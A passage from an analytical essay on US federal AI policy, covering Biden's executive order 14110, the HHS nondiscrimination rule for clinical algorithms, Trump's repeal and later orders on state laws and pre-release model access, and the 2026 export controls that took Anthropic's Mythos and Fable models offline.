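| Guidance | NIST on generative AI; Labor on AI in the workplace; Homeland Security on critical infrastructure; advice on AI in tenant screening and housing advertisements |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Two White House budget office memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it |
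| Rules binding private parties | Commerce's reporting requirement; a civil rights rule for health care; a transparency rule for health software; a rule on algorithms that value homes |

Four measures therefore fall in the last group. The White House listed only the measures it thought most significant, so there may be smaller ones, but it had no obvious reason to leave out a major rule.

Three of the four did not depend on the order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had proposed the civil rights rule in August 2022 and the software rule in April 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency not bound by the order, approved the rule on home valuations. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress had already told regulators to write such standards. The fourth, the reporting requirement, did have a doubtful statutory basis.

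Thierer had reason to welcome the rules for the government's own use of AI. The main memorandum requires agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. When an audience member at the forum asked for good examples of local regulation, Thierer cited bills on how governments and police forces use algorithms, calling them "a good use of government time and energy".

Trump had also managed AI policy this way. In 2019 he ordered agencies to plan how they would regulate AI, but Wang and colleagues report that only five of the 40 agencies concerned published a plan. Under Biden's policy on the government's own use of AI, 30 of the 35 largest agencies published a plan or stated that they did not use AI.

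Some of the order's supporters had hoped it would do more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted Maia Hamin of the Atlantic Council, who thought it might lead to "something like a regime for pre-release testing" without waiting for Congress. The government's new AI Safety Institute did begin testing models before release, but under agreements with two developers. Homeland Security's guidelines for critical infrastructure also remained voluntary in the first year, although Biden had told officials to work towards mandating them.

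However, Thierer's word was "indirect", so counting the binding rules does not fully answer him. The government can also influence companies with its money. Under the order, the White House science office wrote a framework that encourages makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers for signs of misuse. The framework is voluntary for the makers, but agencies planned to require anyone with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from makers who follow it. The government is also the largest buyer in the American economy, so its conditions for buying AI could affect the products that companies sell to other customers.

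Guidance can have an effect similar to regulation if it comes from an agency with the power to sue. Sonderling noticed "a lot of repetition" in what agencies published after the order, with the same advice about governance, transparency and civil rights coming from bodies that could not necessarily make new law. A cautious company might well treat that advice as a requirement. This is the strongest version of Thierer's complaint, but at the forum he gave no example of a company that had changed or abandoned a product because of the order.

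### The health department's AI rule

Smith cited the civil rights rule for health care as evidence that agencies were being careful, but was wrong about the rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Smith told the forum that HHS had proposed a whole section on AI and, after reading the public's comments, "retracted or stood down that provision".

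HHS in fact kept the provision and strengthened it. HHS's proposed rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), would have prohibited discrimination through the use of "clinical algorithms". In the final rule, published in the Federal Register a month before the forum, HHS renamed these "patient care decision support tools" and confirmed that they include AI. It also added two duties in response to comments, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Hospitals, insurers and others under the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk that each such tool leads to discrimination.

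One version of a formula for kidney function, for example, gives a different result if the doctor enters the patient as Black, and its use has led to fewer specialist referrals and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. In its letter explaining the rule, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests that a hospital could switch to a version without race, or keep the old formula and make sure that Black patients do not lose referrals because of it. The office mentions audits as a way to reduce risk but does not require them. The general prohibition took effect in July 2024, and the two new duties followed in May 2025.

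Smith may have had a narrower decision in mind. According to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, HHS left out tools that do not directly affect patient care and asked for more comments on whether to cover them. That was cautious, but the rule still covered AI.

The rule is weaker evidence for Thierer than it first appears. It does bind private hospitals and insurers, and HHS presented the AI provision as "one of the key pillars" of its response to the order, in an announcement reproduced in the North Carolina Medical Society's *New HHS Rule Strengthens Nondiscrimination Protections*. But HHS was crediting the order with work that had started much earlier. Mintz (2024) recounts that the department became interested in the subject during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it learned of possible bias in states' plans for allocating scarce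 care. Section 1557 also expressly authorizes the health secretary to write regulations. Because the two duties get their legal force from the statute, they were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) in February 2026, more than a year after Trump revoked the order.

Critics can still make a narrower objection. Congress prohibited discrimination but did not require hospitals to search their software for it. HHS added that duty in the final rule, after Biden had signed the order, and Thierer could fairly call it a broad reading of a delegated power. The usual defense would be that an agency with the power to implement a prohibition can also require reasonable precautions. That defense is stronger because HHS let hospitals choose their precautions.

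The learning period moratorium is also ambiguous about rules like this one. Thierer wanted to postpone new regulation of AI while relying on civil rights law, but he did not say what should happen when an agency writes a new rule to apply an old civil rights statute to AI. This rule should be one of the easier cases for him because it isn't specific to AI. A hospital has the same duties when it uses a paper flowchart as when it uses a machine-learning model.

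## What replaced the order, and how did the speakers judge it?

Trump first replaced Biden's order with a policy of promoting AI and removing rules that might slow it, which RTP contributor Neil Chilson welcomed. In June 2026, Trump invited developers to give the government early access to powerful new models, and ten days later his Commerce Department forced one company to take two models offline. Chilson and two other RTP speakers, Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, reacted quite differently to the June order.

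### The repeal

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders, including Order 14110, but set no new AI policy. Three days later he set one in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three senior advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. They also had to start reviewing everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. If they found an action that obstructed the new policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

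Revocation ended Biden's instructions at once. Commerce no longer had a presidential order to collect reports from AI developers, and agencies could drop the few tasks that were not due until 2025. Revocation did not undo finished regulations, because an agency usually has to go through another public rulemaking to repeal a rule it issued under a statute. The health department's civil rights rule therefore stayed in effect after the order ended.

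Guidance is easier to withdraw, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the future of the White House budget office's two memoranda on using and buying AI was now uncertain. Wiley also noted that Trump had so far left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks in office. One was a plan to lease federal land for AI data centers, and the other included research on AI and cybersecurity.

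### The government's own use of AI

Order 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise the two memoranda. The office replaced them on 3 April 2025, about ten days late.

The new memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, kept much of Biden's system. Agencies still needed a chief AI officer and still had to test and monitor any AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. They had to stop using any such system that could not meet the minimum standards. The budget office merged Biden's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". It dropped the specific duty to assess these systems for fairness and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and put more weight on the chief AI officers' job of getting their agencies to adopt AI. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, kept the aim of avoiding dependence on a single supplier and added a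 preference for American products.

Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, discussed the memoranda with Aram Gavoor on RTP's Tech Roundup 26. Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, had held a senior post in the budget office's branch that reviews regulations. The Federalist Society's description of the episode, *Making Sense of Recent White House AI Policy*, mentions "the importance of innovation and procurement" but not what either speaker concluded. Procurement was a sensible focus, because a president can set conditions for what the government buys without facing the legal doubts about Biden's reporting requirement.

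### State laws and the AI Action Plan

RTP had turned to the states as Trump's second term began. *How are the States Approaching AI?*, the Federalist Society's page for Tech Roundup 25, asks whether each state should have its own approach or whether large states such as California and Texas should lead. Two guests came from different sides of that debate. Sunny Gandhi worked for Encode, an advocacy group, and had led its co-sponsorship of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test advanced AI systems. Dean Ball had been a researcher at the Mercatus Center. He later became a senior AI adviser at the White House science office, then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

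The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan proposed more than 90 federal actions under three headings: speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and extending American leadership abroad. They ranged from faster approval of medical AI tools to changes in export controls on advanced chips.

The Federalist Society held a panel on the plan in August and released it as Deep Dive 307 in RTP's podcast series, although the event page, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists no sponsor. According to the Society's summary of the debate, supporters liked the light regulation, the push to deploy AI quickly at home and abroad, and the warnings against "ideological bias" in AI systems. Critics thought the plan removed safeguards and favored large technology companies, and that the administration was undermining it by cutting research elsewhere. The panelists were Chilson, Mario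 Loyola of the Heritage Foundation, and Asad Ramzanali, who had worked in Biden's White House, but the summary does not show which of them held which views.

Chilson had already given his view on *Rapid Response to the AI Action Plan* (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal publication *Lawfare* recorded within hours of the plan's release. He saw the plan as a turn away from the previous administration's "risk fearing approach" and was especially pleased by its support for open-source AI, which he had not taken for granted. But he complained that it did too little about state regulation. The plan suggested that some federal funding might depend on whether a state had burdensome AI laws, which Chilson found "pretty soft".

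Other guests on that podcast had more mixed views on whether the plan removed safeguards. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations praised its support for research on testing and controlling AI models, and for investment in biosecurity. She was less impressed by the instruction to delete "misinformation" and other terms from the government's guidance on AI risk, since a list of banned words seemed an odd way to protect free speech. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, doubted that agencies would carry out recommendations that had no deadlines, including the plan's safety measures.

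### The December 2025 order

Trump wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI in conflicting ways. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and Congress later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

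The order preempts no state law, because a president generally cannot do that alone. Its purpose, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), was to have federal agencies put pressure on states and prepare the ground for preemption later:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considered unlawful.
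- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws, including part of a $42.45 billion program for broadband.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national transparency standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its own statute displaces state AI laws.
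- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

Bullock expected the lawsuits to struggle. The administration's main constitutional argument was that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws are generally valid unless a state is deliberately favoring its own businesses over outsiders, and the best-known AI laws don't do that. Under an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down an AI safety law on that basis, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits were too small, a kind of policy choice that *Ross* leaves to legislators.

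He took the threat to grants more seriously. Commerce would try to withhold the more than $21 billion of broadband money that was not going to be spent on building networks. A rich state such as California could give up its share and keep its AI laws, but a poorer, more rural state might give up its laws to keep the money. The order could therefore have the most effect in conservative states that regulate AI lightly anyway.

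Bullock also said that affected companies could already challenge state laws themselves, but at the time he knew of no such lawsuit against the most prominent laws. By June 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department had intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Some of the strongest political objections came from the right. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called the policy "AI Amnesty", and some Republican governors thought it too broad. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) warned in its commentary *Trump's AI order* that progressives would welcome some of the new federal powers and use them for different ends.

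Among RTP's speakers, Chilson had wanted firmer action against state laws since July, and Thierer's learning period moratorium had a similar aim. Ball had published his own preemption proposal, which would also have added transparency requirements meant to protect children. All of these ideas needed action by Congress to be fully effective. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026 and wanted action within the year, as Frazier, Toner and Ball (2026) discussed the next day in *Trump's New AI Framework with Helen Toner & Dean Ball*. By June, a bipartisan draft bill to temporarily suspend certain state laws was circulating, but states were still passing new ones.

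### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration began to consider checking such models before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, spoke of an "FDA for AI", which resembled the "FDA for Algorithms" that Thierer and Chilson had attacked in 2023. On 8 May Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the president lacked clear legal authority to make such checks compulsory, in *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* Frazier and Ball proposed a voluntary period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model and prepare its own defenses.

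Trump nearly signed an order later that month but called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the delay to overnight lobbying by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI. The draft had invited developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days. Chilson had pointed out that companies released roughly six models in one recent 90-day period.

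The version that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. Much of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers and a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Under its third section, which covers new models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

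PPC Land, a trade publication, called this "a full circle" in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Both policies dealt with dangerous new models, but their terms were quite different.

| | Reporting requirement in Order 14110 | Early access under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a published computing threshold or planning to build them, and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models that the NSA designates because of their cyber abilities, using a classified threshold |
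| What is shared | Information about training, security, model weights and safety tests | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, though companies did not need approval to release a model | No, and the section authorizes no mandatory licence or preclearance |
| Legal basis | The Defense Production Act | The president's general authority, with no statute cited for the access |

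Trump's approach measures danger more directly than Biden's computing-power threshold did. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and Frazier has argued that it is becoming a worse one as openly available models catch up with the leading ones. But a developer could check its own training run against Biden's threshold, while under Order 14409 it has to ask the government whether a model is covered. The classified test also covers only cyber abilities, whereas Biden's definition included help with biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

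For a company that takes part, Order 14409 is also more intrusive than Biden's order, under which Commerce would have received written answers about tests the developer had chosen to run. Officials with access to the model can run their own tests and find problems the developer missed. But they don't learn about computing clusters or planned models this way, and Biden's reports would have covered both.

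The legal question is simpler, at least formally, because Trump needed no statute to issue an invitation that companies could decline. The argument over what the DPA permits therefore does not arise.

### How RTP's speakers judged it

Of the speakers, Chilson viewed Trump's order most favorably. He thought it was better than the "current informal approach" but wanted Congress to act, according to the news article *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Officials had been dealing with developers case by case before the order, so even a loose framework could make the officials' conduct more predictable.

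Frazier concentrated on the gaps when Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, interviewed him for *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (2026). Trump had not said whether he meant 30 calendar days or 30 business days, or how quickly officials had to respond to a company. Frazier wondered why the NSA was in charge rather than the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more obvious expertise in AI. He also said a voluntary scheme could become coercive without a change in the law. An administration could publicly praise companies that joined and criticise those that did not, and customers would notice.

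Thierer thought this had already happened. In remarks Lennett quoted, he called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and dismissed its "voluntarism" as a fiction. His larger fear was that officials would use such an open-ended arrangement to influence other aspects of AI, including what models may say. The order's text gives officials no power over content, so his argument depends on what companies will agree to when the government can hurt them in other ways.

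Free-market groups were also cautious. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the rejection of licensing but warned that the choice of "trusted partners" could turn into industrial policy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thought an administration could use the undisclosed criteria against a company it disliked.

### The export controls on Anthropic

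A test of these warnings came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a special licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a related model already on public sale. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

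Commerce acted after an outside party reported a way around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, already known flaws. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that the same method worked on a competing OpenAI model, which the government had left alone. It called Lutnick's directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That description is not quite accurate, because Fable was already on sale and the government was in effect recalling it. Commerce also relied on export control law, not the June order. But the distinction may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review.

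Thierer held Anthropic partly responsible. He wrote that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting far-reaching controls, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, in the technology newsletter Out of Control, argued that the government's action was worse than licensing because officials had suddenly forced a product with millions of users offline without explaining why. It called for Congress to pass clear standards and put a civilian agency in charge.

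Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, as AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* recounts. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

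In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, treats the two episodes as evidence of such a system. He describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer and says Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. Conner cannot show that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, though the timing makes it plausible. His comparison with Biden is sound, because Section 4.2 never required a company to delay a release, whereas in June 2026 two leading developers withdrew or held back models after the government intervened.

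The framework is hard to judge because it is secret. The administration finished it in early August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies outside the discussions therefore could not see what the government expected of those that took part.

Trump has since extended the cooperative approach. On 29 September he announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political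 Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In 2022 Chilson and Thierer had recommended voluntary audits as an alternative to compulsory ones. The accord is not binding, so a company would break no law by missing the deadline, but it would still need the goodwill of a government that has already taken two models off the market.
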